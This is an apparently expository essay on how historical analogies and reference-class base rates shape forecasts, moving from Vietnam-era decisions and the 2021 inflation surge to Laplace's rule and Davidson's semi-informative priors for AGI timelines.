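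A second experiment showed that a change of emphasis in a history can affect which historical figures and countries people match to a new case. Another 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but they emphasised different people and countries. One focused on Roosevelt and American supplies, and another on Churchill and the British army. Among students who matched a leader with his own country, 11 of the 12 who had read the American version chose Roosevelt and the United States, and 11 of the 13 who had read the British version chose Churchill and Britain. The other two histories encouraged students to separate a leader from his country, mostly without success.

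Two accurate accounts of the Manhattan Project could lead readers to see AI researchers differently, depending on which part of the history each emphasizes. An account that dwells on the physicists who petitioned against using the bomb on Japan makes AI researchers look like people about to lose control of their invention to a government. An account that dwells on the fear that Germany would build a bomb first makes them look like competitors in a race they must not lose.

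Spellman and Holyoak think that once Americans cast Kuwait as the first victim and their own country as the main defender, they easily inferred that their country should fight. That is plausible, but the published results cover only the casting. Although the first group of students also rated statements about the crisis, Spellman and Holyoak didn't report whether those opinions were related to the casting.

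Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, directly tested how a historical episode affects predictions. Some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, and others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had. They then read a fake newspaper article in which the United States took either an uncompromising or a conciliatory line in nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave over the next five years. If people apply the lesson, they should expect a worse outcome when American policy repeats the mistake they have just read about.

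In the first experiment, with 132 mostly Belgian students, the average forecast was about 12 points worse on a 200-point scale when the policies matched. That difference disappeared in a replication with 392 British adults. Across all four experiments, which also covered Italy's part in the fight against Islamic State and the Catalan referendum, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations overall and 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation.

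This effect is much weaker than the anchoring effects found with arbitrary numbers, which suggests that a paragraph of history has little influence on people who already have views about the case. Professional AI forecasters know a great deal about AI, so a brief historical reminder may not change their views much. But Ghilani and colleagues tested only a short text about one of the most familiar events in European history. A comparison that someone has believed for twenty years could have a larger effect, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

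### Reasons or excuses

Khong, a political scientist, studied people who did hold such beliefs and had to act on them. In February 1965 the United States decided to bomb North Vietnam, and in July to send large numbers of ground troops. At a meeting on 21 July, after the diplomat George Ball had argued against sending troops, the ambassador to South Vietnam, Henry Cabot Lodge, lost patience and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

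Khong writes arguments of this kind as a proportion:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

Here A is Munich, B is Vietnam, X is Western indolence and Y is a world war. Lodge took three terms as known: indolence at Munich, indolence over Vietnam, and the world war that followed Munich. From these he inferred the fourth, a world war that would follow indolence over Vietnam. The inference works only if indolence caused the earlier war and would have the same effect in South-East Asia. The formula includes neither condition, and people in a tense meeting can easily overlook both.

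Lodge may have wanted to send troops anyway and mentioned Munich to win the argument. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) concluded that members of the US Congress mostly used Munich and Vietnam to justify choices that ideology and party had already determined. Similarly, someone who cites electricity in support of a long AI timeline may have settled on that timeline before making the comparison.

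Khong argues that the comparisons did more than justify the decisions. He counted the ones that officials used in private as well as in public, and interviewed many of the surviving participants. Private use matters because officials have less need of propaganda among colleagues who have read the same cables. Khong also asked whether the comparisons could explain which option the officials chose. Korea was the most common comparison in support of the two decisions. Officials remembered it as a war in which the United States had successfully defended the southern half of a divided country, but also as one that China had entered when American troops went too far north. That memory favours fighting in Vietnam with restraint, which fits President Lyndon Johnson's gradual escalation. Officials who only wanted an excuse for war could have relied on Munich, which contains no warning about going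 too far.

This is the best evidence that remembered episodes shape real decisions, but it isn't conclusive. Officials in 1965 could have feared Chinese intervention just by looking at a map. People also try to persuade their colleagues and themselves in private.

Speakers can win support by citing history in public. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, showed 4,444 Americans foreign policy scenarios. When a president justified a policy with a historical comparison, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than when he made no comparison. Other reasoned justifications worked just as well. So a researcher who compares AI to Hiroshima in a speech may be reporting how she reached her view, or may be using the comparison because audiences respond well to reasons.

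People who agree on which episode to compare with a new case can still disagree about its lesson. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, cites Khong's finding that some Americans concluded from Vietnam that the United States should get out of such wars, while others concluded that it should have fought harder. Hornstein finds both lessons in the Obama administration's strategy in Afghanistan, which was to send more troops and then leave.

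### Remembering the 1970s

Leaders often compare a new case to an event their own generation lived through. British and French politicians who remembered the First World War as the result of rigid diplomacy were conciliatory towards Hitler. Anthony Eden, who had judged Hitler correctly in the 1930s, saw Egypt's president Nasser as another Hitler in 1956, and the attack on Suez that followed was a disaster for Britain. These cases suggest that people choose historical comparisons from their own experience. Inflation allows a better test, because economists regularly survey people of different ages and can check their predictions within a year.

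In 2021 US consumer prices rose at an average annualised rate of 6.93%, and almost nobody had expected it. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, starts with a simple statistical model in which inflation depends on the previous month's inflation. After the first month, it produces forecasts from a single rule:

next month's forecast = α + ρ × this month's forecast

If the rule runs for long enough, the forecast settles at α / (1 − ρ). The model fitted to the full record from 1960 to 2020 has α = 0.49 and ρ = 0.86, so it settles at 3.5%. The model fitted only to 1973–1980, when oil prices soared, has α = 0.83 and ρ = 0.90, so it settles at 8.3%. Stevanović ran both versions forward from December 2020. The full-record version stayed close to its average of 3.52% all year. The 1970s version climbed from 4.4% in January to 7.5% in December and averaged 6.19%.

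More sophisticated methods did no better than the full-record version. Five machine-learning models trained on about 128 economic series produced an average forecast of 3.00%. Like many human forecasters, they had learned mostly from decades of low inflation.

Americans over 60 could remember the 1970s. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the price data, they expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while people under 40 expected 3.0%. By mid-2021 the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group's expectation stayed below 5% all year.

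Stevanović explains the difference with a theory of experience-based learning that the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel published in 2016. In their model, people estimate how inflation behaves from the inflation they have lived through. They weight each new observation in inverse proportion to the length of their experience, so someone with 20 years of experience gives this month's prices twice as much weight as someone with 40. Older people should therefore have expected more inflation at first, and younger people should have caught up as prices rose. The gap had in fact almost vanished by 2024.

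Older people might have been right by luck. Even before 2020 they expected about half a percentage point more inflation than younger people did, and someone who always expects high inflation will be right whenever it comes. The gap widened to nearly two points in 2021, which is better evidence that memory mattered, because constant pessimism can't explain the change. But people over 60 also differ from people under 40 in what they buy, what they own and what news they follow, and the survey comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of memory.

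To isolate the effect of experience, Stevanović gave the same data and instructions to two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, and changed only a short biography. One persona was an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, another was one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and a third had no biography. Each model made five forecasts for each persona at four dates in 2021, 120 in all. With the data available in January, the experienced persona forecast average inflation of 3.87% for the year and the young one 2.42%. The gap rose from 1.45 points to 1.70 in April and fell to 0.38 in October. The forecasts made without a biography fell between the other two every time.

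The written explanations show how the difference arose. The experienced persona took the 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation and compared the situation with 1972–1974. The young persona dismissed it because money growth after 2008 had not led to inflation, and compared the situation with 2010–2012.

Both language models were trained on text written after 2021, so they had probably seen the outcome they were asked to forecast. Stevanović assumes that this knowledge raised every persona's forecast equally and so did not affect the gap between them. That may be false, since the experienced persona's biography mentions the oil embargo and stagflation, which also appear in many later articles about 2021. He replies that leaked knowledge of the outcome would not explain why the gap narrowed as more data came in. Even so, the experiment shows what a language model writes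 when it plays an economist who remembers the 1970s, and real economists with such memories may think differently.

Experience could influence which comparisons experts choose for AI in the same way. One researcher may have seen funding collapse after the promises of the 1980s, while another who started in 2015 has seen little except rapid improvement. Stevanović's results give reason to expect different timelines from the two, but they don't show whose experience is more representative. Personal memory also can't explain why people cite the electrification of American factories, since nobody alive remembers it.

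### Choosing the right decade afterwards

Stevanović says he made the comparison with the 1970s in May 2021, before people knew that inflation would reach 7% and the choice became easy. He had lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia. He adds that the warning signs were visible even earlier. By December 2020, an index of supply-chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average, oil prices were rising quickly, and interest rates were low. He also applied his method to the inflation surge of 1979 and came within half a point of the actual figure.

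His other checks are less reassuring. He tried 56 different windows of years, and 34 of them gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have known which windows would do well. His most accurate method, which added the forecasting errors of 1978–79 to the standard forecast, gave 6.83%. When he averaged the errors over the whole of 1973–1980 instead, the forecast fell to 5.00%. Another version selected the most relevant months automatically and gave 7.82%, but Stevanović had already set it to look for months with similar oil price growth.

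The Korean War offered a rival comparison. Inflation jumped when the war began and soon fell back, roughly as officials who called the 2021 inflation "transitory" expected. Stevanović rejects the comparison partly because surging demand drove the Korean War inflation, whereas supply shortages drove that of the 1970s. Yet he also cites research that found demand was the main cause of post-pandemic inflation. Someone who had read that research in advance could have used Stevanović's criterion to choose the Korean War instead.

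Stevanović accepts that the method succeeded because the period after the pandemic "did, in fact, resemble the 1970s", and that economists still need a systematic way to choose the precedent. A fair test of the comparison would also include the times it failed. People who feared a return of the 1970s when the money supply grew after 2008 had a coherent explanation of why it would happen, but the inflation they feared did not come for more than ten years.

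## How past cases are turned into a probability

A forecaster who relies on one precedent, like the people who feared a return of the 1970s after 2008, can't tell how often such precedents mislead. Someone who takes the outside view uses a set of cases instead. Daniel Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo made the general case for this in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), arguing that people tend to treat each problem as unique, ignore the statistics of the past, and base their predictions on plans and scenarios, which makes them too optimistic.

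Kahneman's best-known example is a failure of his own. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he gave his own estimate, but he hadn't connected it with the project, and his estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's.

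The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Nobody ever used the textbook. The story is persuasive partly because eight years falls within Fox's range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and says it shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. Fox's statistics came from his memory of a few teams, and Kahneman claims only that they were good enough to show that the two-year estimate was badly wrong.

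### Correcting a guess

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already set out the method in five steps in *Intuitive Prediction*, using the example of a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book.

1. Choose a reference class. Other books by the same author are the closest match, but there may be only a few of them. Hardcover novels in general supply plenty of data but differ too much from one another. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
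2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class, including the average and the spread. Suppose that books on this topic sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular to this book. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how well such guesses predict sales, as a correlation ρ. A publisher who could say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time has a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
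5. Move the guess towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (guess − class average) = 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If the publisher's impressions had nothing to do with sales, ρ would be 0 and the best estimate for every book would be 4,000. The publisher should keep the estimate of 12,000 only if their impressions are never wrong. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the class average is the base rate, and a forecaster can adjust it for the details of the case with Bayes' rule. Kahneman later called the baseline an anchor for further adjustments. The estimate should move toward this anchor because it is informative, unlike a random number from a wheel of fortune.

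The same correlation, ρ, determines how uncertain the forecaster should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of plausible outcomes for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. When ρ is 0.4, the range is 92% as wide, so an expert whose guesses correlate moderately with the truth should be almost as uncertain as someone who knows only the range for the class.

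Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that the procedure will rarely predict an outcome beyond any seen before. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to spot the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but a weaker one for someone considering a single technology, who cares mainly about whether it is the exception.

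Kahneman and Tversky also described some problems as essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Predicting when transformative AI will arrive looks more like that than like predicting a novel's sales. Rephrasing the question sometimes helps. The costs of developing a new aircraft and a new drug are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the two projects exceed their budgets are not, because overruns depend on how realistically people plan. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure.

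### Railways, roads and missile tests

The method's largest practical use has been in construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, compared the forecast and actual costs of transport projects and found large overruns, which had not shrunk over the 70 years covered by the data. Rail passenger forecasts were even worse, with actual traffic averaging 51% below forecast. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used the cost overruns to calculate "uplifts", the percentages a planner adds to a budget to have a given chance of staying within it.

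| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the uplifts to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Under the rail uplifts, the budget would have to be £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

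These figures are strong evidence that planners were too optimistic, and adjusting for that would probably have improved their forecasts. But they don't show whether using reference classes makes forecasts more accurate, because none of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast. Flyvbjerg also thinks that many of the errors were deliberate, because cities that understate their costs are more likely to win funding. An uplift corrects for deliberate errors as well as optimism, so a forecaster with no incentive to mislead needs a smaller one.

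Railways are also unusually well suited to the outside view. Flyvbjerg expects it to help most with projects that are new to a place but use familiar technology, such as a city's first metro. He acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent. Even in construction, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding comparable projects with valid data is the hardest and most time-consuming part of the work.

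Flyvbjerg cites an experiment with students that comes closer to a test. New students at a college expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers, which can't be true of the average student. Researchers asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for a prediction, and this group's average expectation was 20% lower. The second group was still overconfident, but the questions had lowered its estimates just by reminding students of facts that both groups already knew.

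The best experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or none, and followed them through four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Each year forecasters chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes and base rates, along with averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases.

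Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and those trained in probability averaged 0.38, an improvement of 10%. The gains in the following years were 12%, 6% and 7%, which makes them reliable but small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.42 by giving the correct answer a probability of 54%, and 0.38 by giving it 56%.

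It isn't clear how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases, which is closer to the inside view. That group improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about base rates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used. Their average standardised score, where lower is better, was 0.17 on forecasts where they cited comparison classes and 0.37 on forecasts where they cited no principle. But the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and those who did may already have been better forecasters.

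Each tournament also lasted less than a year, so the forecasters were predicting events a few months away, such as elections, missile tests and sanctions, which have plenty of precedents. The experiment is good evidence that brief training helps with such questions, but much weaker evidence that it helps with a question about 2040 and a technology nobody has built.

### One case, many classes

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues point out that the agencies' assessments never mentioned how common such weapons are. About 4% of the world's 194 countries had nuclear weapons or probably did. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%, and counting only the 18 countries of the Middle East raises it to 17%. Any of these numbers should have made the analysts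 reconsider their confidence, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and an analyst who knew that could reasonably have started with a probability well above 17%. Countries with such a history are a more relevant comparison than the Middle East, but there are hardly any of them.

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so the two rates support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

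Suppose a case belongs both to class A, in which an event happens with frequency f(A), and to class B, in which it happens with frequency f(B). If f(A) and f(B) differ, they can't both be the probability for this case. They also don't determine the frequency among cases that belong to both classes. In Venn's example, 90% of English people in Madeira suffer and 90% of tuberculosis patients there benefit. If each group has 100 people and ten people belong to both, all ten could benefit, as long as the 90 other English people suffer and 80 of the 90 other patients benefit. All ten could also suffer, if 80 of the 90 other English people suffer and all the other patients benefit. Venn's two frequencies are therefore compatible with any answer for John Smith, from certain benefit to certain harm.

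The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form in the 1930s and 1940s, held that the probability of an event is its frequency in a class, so the choice of class was an unavoidable difficulty for him. Many people have taken this as a reason to reject his view of probability. In a 2007 article called *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argued that the rival views have the same difficulty in other forms:

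- On the classical view, probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable, so it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
- On the logical view, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence someone counts.
- On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features of the arrangement someone includes in the description.

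On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief. If the view allows any consistent set of beliefs, it doesn't need a reference class, but Hájek argues that it then doesn't make clear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. Requiring beliefs to match known frequencies would give people a reason to rely on them, but they would again have to choose which frequencies to use. A forecaster who calls 10% "just my subjective probability" faces the same problem if she wants anyone else to take the number seriously.

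Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as relative to a condition. John Smith's chance of benefiting is 10% given that he is English and 90% given that he has tuberculosis. These statements don't contradict each other, so there is no longer a puzzle about what his "real" probability is. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle whether John Smith should buy a ticket.

### Ways to choose

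Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, where companies can group millions of people by age, sex and smoking. With fewer cases, the narrower class may be too small to be useful. If we treat the 194 countries as a sample, the 13% figure has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and the 17% figure for the Middle East has a standard error of about 9, so the difference could easily be noise. Sometimes there is no single narrowest class. For example, English people and tuberculosis patients overlap, but neither group contains the other. Reichenbach thought the only remedy in such cases was to gather more data on the overlap.

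Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, considers the choice between precise statistics for a broad class and vague ones for a narrow class. He shows that one can often derive a precise estimate for the narrow class from the frequency in the broad one, which removes the dilemma. But an estimate derived this way can't reveal an unmeasured difference between the two classes.

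Another answer is to group cases by what causes the outcome. *The propensity theory* (2007) does this with a version of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. If tuberculosis patients benefit from Madeira's warm air and the English suffer there because they drink too much of the wine, then a sober John Smith should go. People usually argue about reference classes this way, and it can rule out silly ones. But it requires knowledge of the causes, which people who take the outside view hoped to do without.

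A forecaster can also use several classes and give each a weight. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* does this for the danger from AI, using many reference classes and partly intuitive weights. The result depends less on any one choice, and readers can see which classes raise or lower it. But the weights are judgments about relevance, so the original problem remains in a milder form. The result also depends on the method of averaging. If one class gives a frequency of 10% and another gives 0.1%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. Averaging can also hide ignorance. For John Smith it gives 50%, although everyone like him might benefit or nobody might.

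*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A bank with a million borrowers, for example, can check its predictions against the default rates in many overlapping groups and correct them where they are off. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody will be able to check a forecast of it this way.

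### When the event has never happened

If an event has never occurred in a class of past cases, its base rate is zero. But few people would conclude that human extinction is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. The usual remedy is to treat the chance of the event in each case as an unknown number p, start with a prior distribution over p, and update that distribution using the past cases.

A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and a and b behave roughly like numbers of imaginary earlier cases with and without the event. If the cases are independent once p is known, the probability of n cases in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability:

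p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) × (1 − p)^n = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(a, b + n), so its mean is the expected chance of the event in the next case:

a / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally likely at the start, and the formula becomes 1/(n + 2). This is a special case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Some forecasts of when AI will arrive use similar arithmetic, with years or amounts of research as the cases.

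Freitas-Groff uses a = b = 0.5, which puts more of the prior near 0 and 1, and applies it to past inventions that might have seemed threatening when they were new. None of them caused human extinction. Someone who sorts such inventions into seven broad categories gets one answer, and someone who counts 81 separate inventions gets another:

seven cases: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 7) = 0.5/8 ≈ 6.3%

81 cases: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 81) = 0.5/82 ≈ 0.6%

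Freitas-Groff's published figures are 6.33% per category and 0.61% per invention. Both calculations use the same history, but the results differ about tenfold because they count cases differently. For example, counting the hydrogen bomb separately from the fission bomb adds a case without an extinction, even though the events are the same.

The two percentages do refer to different things, a whole category of inventions and a single invention. An average category here contains about 12 inventions. Under the finer count, the chance that at least one of the next 12 inventions causes extinction is

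1 − (81.5/82) × (82.5/83) × … × (92.5/93) ≈ 6.7%

which is close to the 6.3% for one category. So the two ways of counting roughly agree when they cover the same amount of invention. The forecaster still has to decide whether AI is comparable to one past invention or to a dozen, and the record of past inventions doesn't settle that.

A clean record also does not rule out a substantial risk. Freitas-Groff calculates that if the true chance of extinction had been about 49% per category, or 5.5% per invention, there would still have been a 1% probability of no extinction so far. Some philosophers also think that a record free of extinction is weaker evidence of safety than the formula assumes, because people can only count past inventions if they have survived them all.

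Because the data contain so little information, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Laplace's version gives 11% for seven cases and 1.2% for 81, almost double the figures from Beta(0.5, 0.5). If the event had happened k times, the numerator would be a + k, so the choice of a would matter less as k grew. When k is zero and there are many cases, halving a roughly halves the estimate. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is a standard choice for a prior meant to favour no particular answer, but its mean is one half, so taken literally it implies that the first threatening invention in history had a 50% chance of wiping out humanity.

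## Historical comparisons behind predictions of when transformative AI arrives

Laplace's rule has the same flaw when applied to the arrival of AI. AI research began in earnest with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a case, the rule gives a 50% chance of human-level AI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) kept this kind of arithmetic but took the starting probability from history. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving.

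### Ambitious research goals

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The probability this person should give to AGI by some later date depends mostly on f, the chance of success in the first year of research. Four reference classes helped to set f:

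| Reference class | Reasoning | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Past successes typically took about 75 years, but AGI may be harder and a list of successes omits failures. | About 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | There were perhaps ten, and it would be surprising if more than one arrived every twenty years. | Below 1/100 |
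| Inventions that transformed work and society | History contains perhaps two. | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. | About 1/170 |

Davidson thinks the first class is the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the data on conjectures are the best. Those data predate AI systems that prove conjectures. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He acknowledges that he picked these classes because he could get numbers from them, and that others may be more relevant.

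A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists the successes in the first class. Physicists in 1930 did not know about the strong nuclear force, and 15 years later the United States had an atomic bomb. Electrification in the United States and Britain took from 1880 to 1960. Steam took from 1712, when the first commercial engine appeared, to 1860, when it supplied 80% of American power. The mean for the whole list is 78 years. A forecaster would make very different predictions from the bomb alone than from electrification alone, but the supplement puts both in the same class.

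To get from f to a forecast, Davidson uses a Beta prior with a = 1 and b = 1/f − 1, which has a mean of f. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the following year is 1/(1/f + n). Multiplying together the chances of failure for the next m years makes most of the terms cancel:

chance of success within m years = 1 − (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

At the end of 2026, n is 70. For the next 20 years the formula gives:

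f = 1/50: 1 − (49 + 70)/(49 + 90) = 1 − 119/139 ≈ 14%

f = 1/300: 1 − (299 + 70)/(299 + 90) = 1 − 369/389 ≈ 5%

f = 1/1000: 1 − (999 + 70)/(999 + 90) = 1 − 1069/1089 ≈ 2%

Davidson's published figures for the same three values are slightly lower, at 12%, 4.2% and 1.5%, because he counted 64 years of failure by 2020 and looked only 16 years ahead, to 2036.

A forecaster can also set f from a single historical episode. Under this prior, f = 1/N means even odds of success within N − 1 years. Someone who thinks AGI is about as hard as the atomic bomb would choose f = 1/16, or even odds within 15 years, which gives a 19% chance of AGI in the next 20 years. Electrification, at 80 years, gives 12%, and steam, at 148 years, gives 8%. Steam took ten times as long as the bomb, but the forecast falls by only a little more than half because, after 70 years without AGI, a forecaster who started from the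 bomb has already concluded that AGI is harder.

Someone who started with an annual chance of 1 in 300 would lower it only to 1 in 370 after the same 70 years without AGI. Davidson concludes that the long record of failure can't by itself justify giving AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

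Calendar years may be the wrong unit, however, because AI research has grown by roughly 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in cumulative research effort as a case, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, the estimate was 15%. After combining the three methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% estimate should fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

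The list of successes is open to criticism because it leaves out projects that failed. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* divides the estimate of f by three for this reason, but also argues that researchers rarely spend decades on a hopeless project. Fusion power, Quiggin's comparison, is a difficult case for that argument, because physicists have worked on it since the 1950s without producing a commercial power station.

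A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objects that a "first trial" has no clear meaning in research. The method does give 1957 a better chance of producing AGI than any later year, which is odd. Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several steps, so that success in the early years is very unlikely. The odd start matters less than it might seem, because if both kinds of model give the same chance of success over the first century, their annual probabilities differ by less than a factor of two after about fifty years.

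A more damaging problem is that Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI already is. In 2021 he thought this made his probabilities for the next few years too high, because the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. He meant the result as a prior for people to update. A forecaster who accepts f = 1/300 starts with a 5% probability of AGI by 2046, or odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, they should move to even odds if recent progress is 19 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. They could defend a ratio of that size by giving great weight to the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams describes, or reject it because they think mathematics is unusually easy for machines.

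Davidson's result depends on his own judgment as well as on the reference classes. He set the weights by intuition and sometimes revised his inputs when the probability they produced looked unreasonable. Revising them this way is a sensible check for mistakes, but it also let his view of the answer influence how he used the historical comparisons.

### Growth over thousands of years

The economist Robin Hanson based a forecast on an even smaller set of cases. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he showed that three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit estimates of world output over two million years. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each new period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the period before.

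If the pattern continues, something will replace the industrial economy and grow a hundred times faster. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list, gave the current doubling time as 15 years, so the next one would be about 55 days. Growth by a factor of 300 takes log₂(300) ≈ 8.2 doublings, or 123 years at 15 years each. Hanson wrote that the industrial period had already lasted about a century, so the pattern implies that it would end roughly in the 2020s.

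Hanson's own forecasts were less precise. His message forecast a transition within about 50 years and a new doubling time of between one month and four years, whereas the paper's abstract mentions a doubling time of days and a transition within a century. He fairly called the evidence weak, since three periods contain only two transitions. The method also doesn't involve AI. A machine that can do human work is the most obvious possible cause of such growth, but a forecaster has to get that idea from outside the method.

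The same history may not contain separate periods at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the speed of growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either a new mode or one continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, developed the second possibility. A simplified version of his model, without its random shocks, is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

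Here Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, for instance because a richer world feeds more people, who have more ideas. Output then becomes infinite on a definite date, and the time remaining is:

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

When the model includes the random shocks and is fitted to the historical data, the chance of such an explosion reaches 50% in 2047, according to a reader's summary under a copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman treats the result as a sign that the present course is unstable and could end in either explosion or collapse.

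However, growth has not been accelerating lately. If B is 0.5, the growth rate of the two decades before 2021, about 3.5% a year, would put the explosion 1/(0.5 × 0.035) ≈ 57 years away. An explosion in 2047 would have required the world economy to be growing at more than 7% in 2020. Adjusting the full model to fit recent growth also delays its predictions. Its median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, but this becomes about 2075 if the model has to start from 3.5% growth in 2020, and 2110 or later if it has to start from 2%. The ancient data add to the uncertainty because there are no direct measurements of world output in the Bronze Age.

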